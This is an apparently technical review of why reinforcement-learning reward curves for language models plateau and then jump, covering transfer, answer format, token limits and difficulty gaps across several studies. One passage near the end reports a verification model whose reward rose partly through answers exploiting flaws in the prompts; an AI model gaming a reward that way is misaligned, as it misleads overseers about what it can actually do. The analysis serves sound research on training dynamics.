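The derivation also does little to distinguish one learning process from another. It shows that each law's error shrinks with the square of the change in the probability of a valid strategy over the stretch being fitted. A straight line can match any smooth curve that well over a short enough stretch. Cheng and colleagues do calculate numerical error bounds, which stay below 1% when that probability moves by up to 30%, but many other learning processes would give curves just as close to a line.

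### The oscillator account

The oscillator model in *Predictable GRPO*, which traces the slow start to momentum in the optimizer, leaves single problems out altogether. The curve it fits to the mean reward is

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R0)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

where R0 is the starting reward, R∞ is the final level and ω sets the speed. This gives a slow start, a fast middle and a plateau at the end.

The fits to training reward have R² values of 0.91 to 0.97. For reward on held-out problems, R² is 0.92 to 0.98 with groups of 16, but most of the fits with groups of 4 have values of 0.55 to 0.69. *Predictable GRPO* attributes these lower values to testing the models only every 100 steps.

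In theory, the optimizer settings and one measured slope determine the speed of the curve. But these fits set R0, R∞ and ω by least squares to match each curve. The good fits therefore show that the formula is flexible enough to match the curves, but they don't show that the settings predict them. In a simulation with one problem and eight possible answers, the theory used an independently measured slope and correctly predicted the onset of oscillations for part of the range tested.

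An R² of 0.91 is also a weak test of a fitted curve's shape when the data mostly rise and then level off. A straight line fitted to 1 − e^(−t) from t = 0 to t = 3, where the curve has covered 95% of the distance to its ceiling, already has an R² of 0.88. The line has the wrong shape, but it captures the upward trend, which accounts for most of the variation. Noise in real rewards lowers R² for every candidate curve, which makes it even harder to tell the right shape from a wrong one.

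The same formula can come from a process with no momentum at all. Suppose that all problems start at zero and stay there until they flip, that successes arrive on each one at random at a constant rate ω, and that a problem flips instantly at its second success. The share that has flipped by time t is exactly

1 − (1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

This is the oscillator's curve for R0 = 0 and R∞ = 1. If each problem flipped at its first success, the average would be 1 − e^(−ωt), the simpler saturation law that *Predictable GRPO* sets out to improve. The threshold of two successes is only illustrative. But in this example, smooth improvement shared by all problems and abrupt jumps in thousands of separate problems give exactly the same average, so no amount of data on the average could tell them apart.

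The momentum explanation has its own problems. *Predictable GRPO* places all its language-model runs deep in the overdamped regime, where friction dominates and the effect of inertia dies out almost at once. But the formula it fits is for critical damping, the borderline case just before a spring begins to oscillate. Even with critical damping, a typical momentum setting of 0.9 and fresh rollouts, the steepest point in its equations comes after only 19 updates, too early to explain a long plateau. The equations are also approximations around the curve's final level, so they are not meant to describe a long plateau far below it.

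Independent flips don't explain these runs either. Training lasted for two passes through the data, so each problem contributed at most two groups. Under the GRPO law, a problem needs many more than two groups to climb from a low solve rate, unless each update is very large. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from transfer from other problems, as with the held-out curves.

### Measurements that could separate the accounts

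Logging the share of zero-advantage groups takes no extra work and recovers some of the information lost in averaging. When the mean reward passes 0.5, the share for groups of eight is under 1% in the uniform dataset and about 80% in the evenly spread one. A low share would rule out the explanation that problems flip at scattered times. A high share would support it, but wouldn't show whether the problems flipped because of their own successes or because of transfer.

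A team could find that out by splitting a dataset randomly in half, training on only one half, and testing both throughout with enough attempts to estimate each problem's solve rate. If the model improves on a problem only through that problem's own groups, the untrained half stays flat while the other rises. If all improvement comes from transfer between problems, the two halves rise together, and any plateau ends at the same time in both. The gap between the two curves would measure how much a problem's own groups contribute, and changes in the gap would show whether that contribution grows once successes appear. Khatri and colleagues already report held-out curves, but the comparison would still need repeated tests on a matching sample of the problems they trained on.

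## Why do whole families of problems sometimes jump together?

If a model learns each problem independently, the average solve rate jumps only when all the problems start at nearly the same solve rate and chance has little effect on when each one goes from rarely solved to usually solved. In some runs, the average jumps sharply even though chance should have spread these transitions out. In the clearest cases, a program generated all the problems from a template, so a single procedure solves hundreds of them.

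### One procedure for 742 puzzles

Sun and colleagues built a set of such families, called DELTA, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it never gets right at first. Their main example comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks. The factory can remove the mark at the front of the tape and route the robot by that mark's colour, or add a mark at the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text language and generated new puzzles for it, so a model is very unlikely to have seen any of them before.

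In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. There are 742 training problems and 100 test problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on them. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with fully correct programs still below 0.01%. When Sun and colleagues used this partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched to the strict reward, they got the curve described at the outset, which stayed below 1% for 450 steps and then climbed to nearly 100%.

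They call this grokking, which usually means that a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. Here the reward on the training problems is low until the jump, so the model has not memorised them first.

Two published solutions to the blue-red-red-red puzzle, a test problem, show what the model learned. Before training, the model's factory rejects a robot at the first mark that doesn't fit, so it can find the sequence only at the very start of the tape. After training, the factory returns to an earlier state when a mark doesn't fit and keeps scanning. Every problem in the family needs this procedure, and only the colours differ.

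There was still a weak signal during the plateau before the jump. Each step samples 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.5%, about four of them succeed, nearly always in different groups. Over 450 steps, that makes roughly 1,660 groups with both successes and failures. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, such a group would appear about once every 13 steps.

Separate flips can't easily explain the jump that followed. Each problem came up about 29 times during the plateau, so at a solve rate of 0.5% its own groups would contain only two or three successes. If each problem learned only from its own groups, each mixed group would have to raise the problem's log-odds by about 0.56 for the average problem to flip after 29 visits. By the formula in the previous section, the flip times would then vary by luck with a standard deviation of about half their mean,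 or about 235 steps, and the average would climb over several hundred steps instead of jumping. If the solve rate were below 0.2%, the typical wait for a first success would be longer than the plateau.

A second experiment gives simpler evidence for this. In BouncingSim, the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 of these problems from six families, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. They skipped the warm-up because the model could already solve a few. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 0.7 around step 200. At 48 problems per step, one pass through the data takes 125 steps, so most problems had come up only once or twice by then, and nearly all of the rise must have come from transfer.

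The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none before. It still solved almost none of the special cases with perfectly periodic paths. The jump therefore seems to come from learning to write a working collision simulator, which all six families need.

### What moves the jump

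Sun and colleagues tried to bring the HAS jump forward. In one variant, the trainer stores successful programs and adds up to three recent ones to the group when the same problem recurs. The jump came earlier, as we would expect if the plateau ends once enough successes have accumulated. The climb afterwards was slower than without the stored programs, probably because they came from older versions of the model. In another variant, the trainer also shows the model the tests that its program failed and lets it continue once. This also brought the jump forward but made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong program despite the feedback.

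They also replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles. The model practised three basic families, then one of two intermediate ones, and then HAS. In the REGEX family, the factory checks whether a tape matches a pattern of repeated colours. In the COMPR family, it reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. After REGEX, the model mastered HAS almost completely, but after COMPR its success rate stayed low. The two families are about equally hard for four other language models, though not necessarily for this one. If the difference is real, the model needed practice at matching patterns, and general practice with the puzzle language wasn't enough.

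Partial credit doesn't always lead to a jump. In the PREPEND family, the factory must put a given sequence at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. A likely reason is that the factory can add marks only at the end, so it has to move the whole tape round to get the new marks to the front. A program that does only part of this may pass few additional tests.

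Training the model on REGEX alone produced the same pattern of plateau and jump, as did training Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, on HAS. The REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the jump.

### All nine rules or none

We can only tell how much of a jump's timing is luck by repeating the run many times, which is too expensive with models of this size. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models with about ten million parameters from scratch on a simple game.

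In the game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. Usually the key works four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is 21%, and after two it is 57%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. The test uses nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

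The models learned from nine million games by a scripted player, so the researchers could set how often the data showed the switch. When the switch was common, reinforcement learning improved the model's choices, lowering the probability of using the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raising it from 56% to 77% after two.

They then made switching rare, testing seven rates from one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. With ten models and three group sizes at each rate, there were 210 runs of 200 steps. In 138 runs the model learned none of the nine rules, in 53 it learned all nine, and in 19 it learned some but not all. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points. This is a low bar, but some rises were much larger. In one run the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet the probability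 of switching on that rule rose by 93 points. It had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failure.

In runs that did not take off, the switch became even rarer. The model still won most games with the key, so the updates kept reinforcing the key. When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 decisions, the model lost between a quarter and a half of its small remaining probability of using the hammer. This probability can therefore fall while the reward curve stays flat.

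Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict take-off before training. For each problem in a run, let q be the probability that one attempt by the untrained model switches tools and wins. The expected number of successful groups is then

D = Σ [1 − (1−q)^G]

summed over all groups in the run. At D = 35, half the runs took off. At 10 it was about one in ten, and at 80 about nine in ten.

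This curve bears on the claim that a first lucky success starts the rise. The law they fitted to 400 runs works out to

P(take-off) ≈ 1 − exp(−0.0032 · D^1.5)

If every successful group had the same small chance of starting a take-off on its own, the exponent would be 1, and D would have to grow 22-fold to raise the probability from 10% to 90%. It has to grow only about eightfold. Pooling runs with different models and group sizes can only widen that range, so single lucky successes are a poor explanation. A fixed requirement of 35 successes would give a much narrower range, from about 28 to 43. The explanation seems to lie between these two, with several successes building on each other and some luck in how much each one helps.

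Restarts also suggest that progress builds up before a take-off. When the researchers split the same total training into one, two, four or eight fresh starts, at least one start took off for nine, seven, five and three out of ten models, respectively. If take-off depended only on a lucky event, restarting would have made little difference, except by leaving less time to finish learning after the event.

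### Group size and repeated problems

With the same total number of attempts, larger groups did worse. At the most frequent level of switching, nine out of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, three with groups of 64 and one with groups of 256. The 102,400 attempts cover 25,600 problems in groups of 4 but only 400 in groups of 256. Since the lock has changed in 5% of problems, the hammer can win in only about 20 of those 400, so D can't be much higher than 20, whatever the model does.

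Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain the result by saying that a second winner in a group adds little. But their update rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so two winners in a group of 256 contribute almost twice as much to the gradient as one. Their count of groups still predicts better than a count of winning attempts, even without gradient clipping or with a simpler optimizer, so we don't yet know why it works.

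Showing a problem again creates a new group and a new chance of success. When the model saw the same 400 problems eight times each, with groups of 256, all ten runs took off instead of one. Repetition helped even when the total number of groups stayed the same. With groups of 4, six of ten runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each 32 times.

More training also helped runs discover a rare action. When the action came up once in 232 decisions, none of the original 30 runs took off. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 did, close to the 15.1 that the formula predicted.

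The researchers changed the training recipe in twelve ways and compared 910 runs. Counting groups was the best predictor in every setting, but the number of groups needed varied. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent raised that number two- to threefold. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation raised it by about half. This is surprising, because the division gives relatively more weight to rare successes.

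The figure of 35 applies only to this game and this recipe. The combined fit failed to predict results at lower learning rates and new model sizes when the researchers left those results out of the fit. The largest model had 85 million parameters, all the rules shared one structure, and nobody examined what changed inside the models at take-off. The researchers wanted to repeat the test with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't train it this way.

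### When a success stays local

Physics problems have given nearly the opposite result. When Yang trained a model on 60 hard problems, it improved on those problems but not on others. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, studied a case between this and the puzzles. They wrote templates for 70 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a familiar formula stops working and a different one must replace it. For example, the usual formula for how fast a particle falls through air needs a correction when the particle is very small. Each template produces many problems with different numbers.

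Learning spread easily within a mechanism but hardly at all between mechanisms. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on some of the mechanisms and tested it on the rest. On test problems where the familiar formula fails, accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B improved more, gaining at least 15 points in three of five versions of the training.

Whether the 8B model learned a mechanism depended largely on the starting solve rate. It learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms with a rate below 0.5% and all 10 with a rate above 10%. Ran and colleagues trained the model for 200 more steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it learned none of them. On seven of the eight, it made about 8,500 attempts per mechanism without a single success.

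A randomised experiment shows how local this learning was. Before each of two reinforcement learning runs, the 8B model received zero, one, two or four worked examples for each of 17 difficult mechanisms, with the number chosen at random. It then learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without, even though it was learning other mechanisms at the time. On four mechanisms, it reached almost 100% in the run where it had examples and 0% in the run where it didn't.

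When the reward also depended on judging whether the familiar formula applied, the models did become better at this judgement on mechanisms they had never trained on. So the models could learn a general habit of checking, but not a formula they had never practised.

This suggests why puzzles and physics differ. All HAS problems need the same scanning procedure, so a success on one strengthens almost exactly the skill the others need. Physics problems may share algebra and notation, but if the model is stuck on a different formula in each, a success on one helps little with the rest.

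The effect of transfer also depends on the number of problems. Suppose that each success on a problem raises that problem's log-odds of success by some amount, and every other problem's by 1% of that amount. If all problems succeed equally often, then in a family of 742, the other 741 together raise a problem's log-odds about seven times as much as its own successes do. In a family of 60, the other problems contribute only about 0.6 times as much as its own successes. Even weak transfer can therefore dominate in a large family and be hard to see in a small one.

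Most training probably involves both kinds of learning. In the key-and-hammer game, after 100 steps with each problem seen eight times, the chance of a winning switch grew sixfold on the practised problems and 2.5-fold on new ones. On a logarithmic scale, the new problems gained about half as much as the practised ones. So even in this game, practising a particular problem improved results on it beyond the improvement that carried over to new problems.

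### Answer format and unfinished attempts

A shared cause can be much less interesting than a new procedure. If the checker accepts answers only in a certain form, the solve rate is

p = f · a

where f is the probability that the checker can read the answer and a is the probability that a readable answer is right. If f starts at 0.001, even a problem with a = 0.9 has a solve rate below 0.1%. Once the model learns the form, every problem it could already do becomes "solved". The easy problems supply most of the early successes, and the hard ones benefit as well.

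Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, measured how much accuracy can improve when only the answer's format is rewarded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 competition problems, using 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. One version rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded any answer that a program could read as mathematics, even if it was wrong. For about 15 steps, test accuracy rose equally fast in both versions, reaching about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the version that rewarded only format barely improved.

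Those 15 steps used at most 1,920 of the 17,000 problems, so the early gain was almost entirely transfer. Because it started immediately rather than after a plateau, it was not a jump in the sense used here. But the same learning could produce a jump in a model that rarely gave readable answers at first.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent, with the last column calculated from the others.

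| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Format gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
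| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The share is highest for DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored almost nothing before training, and much lower for the Llama and Mathstral models. We would expect DeepSeek-Math-7B's high share if the checker had been rejecting its answers. The tests are small, and Xin and colleagues sampled only one answer per problem, so differences of a point or two mean little.

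These shares may overstate the role of format. The format reward also led the 7B model to write shorter, more orderly solutions, which could improve the mathematics too. Qwen models can also gain from rewards unrelated to correctness, so a comparison with random rewards would have been useful. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a smaller Qwen model trained on a single problem scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 with a correctness reward than with a format reward. The format reward worked about equally well with one problem or a whole dataset, so the model needs very little variety in its training problems to learn the form of an answer.

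The token limit can act the same way. Suppose the limit is 12,000 tokens and attempts average 14,000, with a standard deviation of 1,500. If lengths follow a bell curve, only 9% finish. If the average falls steadily to 10,000, the share that finishes rises to 91%, most steeply as the average passes the limit. Real lengths vary more between problems, which would make the rise more gradual.

Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models. When he limited answers to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. In four cases, the starting model had often run into the limit used in training. On physics problems with that same limit, these four models gained 0.078 on average from finishing and 0.002 from being right more often. The other sixteen gained 0.002 from finishing and 0.032 from being right more often. So finishing can explain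 most of a rise in scores if the starting model often ran into the limit, but almost none if it rarely did.

### Finding the cause in a training log

A team can usually tell these causes apart if it saves more than the average reward. The most useful record is the number of correct rollouts for each problem at each visit. The team can then check how problems with no success before the jump do on their first visit after it. They should still fail if each problem learns only from its own successes, but most should succeed if the problems share a skill. In a run like the one on HAS, with a solve rate of 0.5% throughout the plateau, about 70 of the 742 problems would have had no earlier success, which is enough for a clear answer.

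| Cause of the jump | Problems with no earlier success | Problems not trained on | Format and finishing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flips from similar starting rates | still fail | no change | steady |
| A shared skill | mostly succeed | rise at the same time | steady |
| Answer format | succeed where the reasoning was already right | rise at the same time | readable answers jump |
| Finishing in time | succeed where attempts were right but too long | rise at the same time | finished attempts jump |
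| A change in which problems the trainer draws | no change | no change | may shift with the problems |

The last row matters because some trainers change the mix of problems during training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that mean training reward stays flat for this reason and measures progress on a fixed validation set instead. Changing the mix could also make the mean reward jump when no problem's solve rate has changed.

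To separate format, finishing and correctness, the team can write the reward as the share of attempts that finish, times the share of those with a readable answer, times the share of those that are right. On a logarithmic scale, their contributions to a change in reward add up exactly. If finishing rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and accuracy among finished, readable answers rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward goes from 0.1 to 0.4, and each accounts for half of the rise on that scale. The newly finished attempts often come from harder problems, which can hide an improvement in accuracy. In Yang's four cases with a tight limit, the gain from being right more often was 0.002, but it was 0.021 when he counted only problems that both models finished. Rechecking saved answers with a more lenient program can similarly test the effect of format.

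As the invented datasets showed, finding mostly mixed groups halfway up the rise would rule out flips at scattered times. Mostly uniform groups, all-wrong or all-right, are harder to interpret because both scattered flips and a shared cause can produce them. For example, a new format may make the easy problems solvable while the hard ones remain unsolved.

It also helps to read a sample of the successful answers from before and after the jump. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs with machine-checked proofs, and its average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. That average combined valid syntax, real solutions and answers that exploited flaws in the prompts, so the increase didn't establish that the model had become better at verification.

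Finally, the team should repeat the run with several random seeds. If the 742 problems flip independently, luck largely averages out. Given the spread of 235 steps calculated earlier, their average flip time would typically vary by only about nine steps between seeds, so a jump that moved by 100 steps would make independent flips very unlikely. If all the problems depend on the same few early successes, the jump can come much later in one run than in another, or not at all, as in the key-and-hammer game. Sun and colleagues list a single seed, so we don't know whether a 450-step plateau is typical even for HAS. Repeating the run would take a lot of computing, since 1,000 steps took them about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors.

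## How does the spread of difficulty set the length of a plateau?

If many problems depend on one skill, a model can learn that skill on the easier ones and then start to solve harder ones it has never solved before. How smoothly this happens depends on how the difficulties are spaced. If the mixture has a gap, a range of difficulties with few or no problems, the model can run out of things to learn from the problems below the gap before it solves any above it.

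### The same mixture with and without a gap

Suppose every problem tests the same skill. The model's ability is a number θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the log-odds of solving the problem are θ − b. Raising θ therefore helps on every problem, whereas in the earlier averages problems didn't affect one another. Under plain gradient ascent, θ rises at a rate equal to the average of p(1−p) over the problems, where p is the probability of solving each one.

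Training starts at θ = 0. In the mixture with a gap, half the problems have b = 0 and half have b = 12, so their starting solve rates are 0.5 and 0.000006. In the filled mixture, difficulties 0, 4, 8 and 12 each account for a quarter of the problems. The problems with b = 4 and b = 8 have starting solve rates of 0.018 and 0.0003. The average difficulty is 6 in both mixtures.

| Time | Mean reward, with gap | Solve rate of hardest problems, with gap | Mean reward, filled | Solve rate of hardest problems, filled |
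|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.13 | 0.000006 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 0.0006 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.0007 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,300 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,350 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the mixture with the gap, the solve rate on the easy problems reaches 0.9 at time 27, but the hard problems don't reach 0.1 until about time 1,280. They then need only about 50 more units to reach 0.9. The reward curve therefore stays near one half for over a thousand units and then jumps. In the filled mixture, the hardest problems reach 0.9 in less than a fifth of the time, although the batch contains half as many of them. The filled mixture also starts with a lower mean reward, so someone who chose the mixture with the higher starting mean would have picked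 the slower one.

The plateau occurs because the easy problems push the model less as it stops failing them, while the hard ones push it very little until it starts to solve them. When the model is halfway across the gap in difficulty between them, each problem's push is about 0.0025, a hundredth of its push when the model solves it half the time. The plateau's length grows roughly as e^(D/2), where D is the width of the gap, so widening the gap by 2 makes the plateau about 2.7 times as long.

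As with a single problem, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would shorten the plateau but not remove it.

### A proof for chains of operations

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its "implicit curriculum" is a progression from easy to hard problems that arises from training on a mixture of them, without any schedule.

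In their task, the model starts from one of d possible states and applies a list of L operations in order. It writes down the state after each operation and gets a reward of 1 only if the last state is right. One part of the network can already carry out any single operation. Training changes only the attention layer, which has to learn which of the L listed operations belongs to the current step. At first it spreads its attention evenly over the list, so the right operation gets a share of 1/L.

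If an operation gets a share A of the attention, its result has a weight of d^(C·A) when the model chooses the next state, where the constant C measures how strongly the fixed part responds. The roughly d unrelated states each have a weight of about 1, so their total weight is about d. When attention is spread evenly over the L listed operations, each gets a share of 1/L, and their results stand out from the unrelated states only if d^(C/L) is larger than d. This requires L to be less than the critical length, C.

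Huang and colleagues prove that training on a single length L succeeds if L is at most C. When L exceeds 2C, the untrained model reaches the right final state with a probability of about 1/d, which is no better than guessing, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with L. Some guesses earn a reward, but almost any path can reach the right state by accident, so these successes contain hardly any information about which operation the model should have attended to. In this setting, a first success on a long problem therefore does not start the rise in that problem's learning curve.

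If the trainer instead supplies the correct state at every step, the model can learn much longer chains from the start. The plateaus in Schaul and colleagues' experiments also disappeared under supervised learning.

**Mixed lengths.** The mixture contains equal shares of several lengths, starting at C, with each length R times the one before. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. It approaches 1 as the model becomes reliable at single steps. For a problem of length L, Huang and colleagues find approximately

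success rate = 1/d + Δ^L

push on the attention ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The factor Δ^L is small for long chains unless each step is very reliable. At Δ = 0.9, it is 0.59 for five steps and 0.009 for 45. The factor 1 − Δ is small once the model makes few errors on chains of a given length. The model uses the same attention parameters for every length, so learning on short chains also helps on long ones. But a longer list contains more wrong operations that can draw attention, so Δ is lower for long chains at the same point in training.

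The next length starts to drive learning when its Δ^L has grown to about the size of 1 − Δ for the current length. If this happens early, the current length still drives learning strongly, and the model improves on both lengths together. If it happens late, the model is almost perfect at the current length, which now adds almost nothing to learning, so progress becomes very slow.

**Large steps between lengths.** Theorem 5.1 covers ratios R that grow without limit as d grows. It measures the plateau from the time the model solves 99% of problems at one length to the time it solves 1% at the next. Up to logarithmic factors, the plateau lasts

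(L_max/η) · d^(C−1)

where L_max is the longest length and η is the step size. The rise from 1% to 99% then takes at most about (L_max/η) times the new length. The lengths are all smaller than d, so for a sizeable C the plateau is far longer than the rise.

**Small steps between lengths.** Theorem 5.2 covers ratios that stay at a fixed size of 2 or more. The plateau then lasts at most about

(L_max/η) · d^(CR/(C+R) − 1)

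With C = 10, the exponent of d is 0.67 for R = 2, 2.3 for R = 5 and 4 for R = 10, compared with 9 in the first theorem. Smaller steps mean more hand-overs between lengths, but the number of hand-overs grows only with the logarithm of d, so the total time still falls.

In this theory, making large steps even larger doesn't lengthen the plateau, because the error on short chains can't fall below a certain level and so keeps driving learning at that strength. The example with θ has no such lower limit, so its plateau keeps growing with the gap.

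### What the proof assumes

The result depends on a highly idealized setting. The number of states goes to infinity, and the operations form a mathematical group in which order matters. Applying operations in the wrong order, or repeating one, must almost never lead to the right final state. The network has one attention layer, whose attention depends only on position labels, and it performs single operations essentially perfectly. The problems differ only in length, so transfer between them is as strong as it could be. Huang and colleagues point out that hard problems in practice may also require rare skills that the easy ones never use.

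The learning rule is REINFORCE, an older method that multiplies each attempt's score vector by its reward. It does not use groups, so it does not subtract a group mean or divide by a group's standard deviation. As in GRPO, the average update still vanishes at both very low and very high success rates, because failed attempts produce no update and the updates average out to almost nothing once nearly all attempts succeed. The plateaus are therefore not a side effect of GRPO's normalisation.

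The analysis also uses the exact average gradient at every step, so there is no sampling noise. There is still a long plateau followed by a fast rise.

### Tests with small models and with multiplication

Huang and colleagues first trained a small network like the one in the proof, with 96 states. They used operations whose order doesn't matter, which breaks one of their assumptions, though they argue this has little effect at the lengths they tested. When the network trained on a single length, it learned chains of 5 operations almost perfectly but made almost no progress on chains of 15 or 45. When it trained on a mix of lengths 5, 15 and 45, it improved on each length in turn, with shorter plateaus. With only 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer chains stayed near zero throughout, even though they made up half of each batch.

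They then trained two language models to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem for 1,000 updates. Every 25 updates, they tested each model on 200 new problems of each length. In runs that trained on only one length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates on three or four digits but stayed at zero on five digits to the end. Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits in such runs, and each run also improved its accuracy on other lengths, up to nine digits.

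| Model | Mixture without large gaps | Mixture with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | every length from 3 to 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

Without large gaps, accuracy improved on one length after another and rose clearly above zero on the longest. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length began to improve only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero for the whole run.

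The comparison for the smaller model is especially useful because both of its mixtures average six digits and have the same shortest and longest problems. Nine-digit problems make up a third of the mixture with gaps and a seventh of the other. The larger model's mixtures are more difficult to compare because 18-digit problems are much harder than 10-digit ones, regardless of the gap.

These runs don't give a safe value for R. The smaller model struggled with a step from three digits to six, a factor of 2, while the larger one managed a step from six to ten, a factor of 1.7. The number of single-digit products grows with the square of N, so doubling the digits quadruples that part of the work. A run in which accuracy never left zero confirms the predicted plateau but not the fast rise that should follow it.

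### Which easier problems help?

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give the clearest demonstration on a task the model could not solve. The model is shown a graph with several branches leading out from a central node and must give the path from the centre to a named end point. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO and five rollouts per problem. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never produced a correct answer in training, so it never received a reward.

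When training also included an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the large graphs too. Training only on these medium graphs raised success on the large ones from zero to about 65% through transfer, and training on both raised it to about 85%. The first successes on large graphs in the mixed run probably came from this transfer too.

Adding smaller graphs, with either two branches of five nodes or five branches of two nodes, did not help. The mean reward stayed at about 0.5 and the success rate on the large graphs stayed at zero. This is the same curve as in the example with a gap, where the model solves the easy half and then stops improving. The model's written reasoning suggests why. After training with two-branch graphs, it often explored only two branches before answering. With two-node branches, it could look up the answer and showed no sign of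 backtracking from a dead end.

The small and medium graphs differed in more than solve rate. Shortcuts that fail on large graphs could solve the small ones, while the medium graphs required the model to search several long branches. Sun and colleagues' two intermediate puzzle families also had very different effects on the target family. Someone building a training set may not know in advance which easy problems teach the right skill, but Prakash and Buvanesh found that knowing this isn't always necessary. When they mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the mean reward rose to 1.0.

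Transfer between neighbouring difficulties also varies with the type of reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model with 107 million parameters on invented stories about people and objects. They varied the number of events the model had to follow and the amount of distracting material. On three kinds of task, such as working out where an object ended up, pass@128 improved about 50–70% as much outside the trained range of difficulty as inside it. On the fourth, which required the model to infer a missing event from its results, performance outside the trained range got worse. Filling a gap with easier problems of this kind might therefore do little to improve performance on harder ones.

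### Does the order matter as well?

The implicit curriculum needs easier problems in the mixture but not a schedule. Some researchers add a schedule anyway, and their results vary widely. The results may depend partly on how often the model already succeeds on the hard problems.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, study this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent learns by REINFORCE to choose a number that hits a target. With a dense reward, which measures how far the agent is from the target, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. Starting three times as far away makes little difference, and a curriculum hardly helps.

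With a sparse reward, the agent gets almost nothing unless it lands close to the target. Let x be the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target, which depends on both the size of the rewarded zone and the agent's own random variation. For large x, the learning time grows like e^(x²/2)/x². According to Vastola and colleagues' exact formula, getting to within a tenth of a width takes about 400,000 times as long from a distance of six widths as from two. If the trainer moved the target away in three stages of two widths each, the whole process would take a little over three times as long as one stage. Their curricula instead change how much the agent explores or how much its inputs vary, which can also make hits more frequent.

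They describe a second danger when the agent is also penalized for effort. The agent can settle on doing nothing, because acting always brings the penalty and hardly ever a reward. A curriculum can then determine whether the agent learns the task at all, not just how quickly.

Visual Sudoku has sparse rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on puzzles with 4×4, 6×6 and 9×9 grids. They split each size into four tiers according to how much deduction a solver program needed. They tested the model on each tier and trained it on one where it succeeded 30% to 80% of the time. With the same warm start and number of rollouts, this schedule raised accuracy on 9×9 puzzles to 21.9%, compared with 3.9% for standard GRPO and 8.6% for DAPO.

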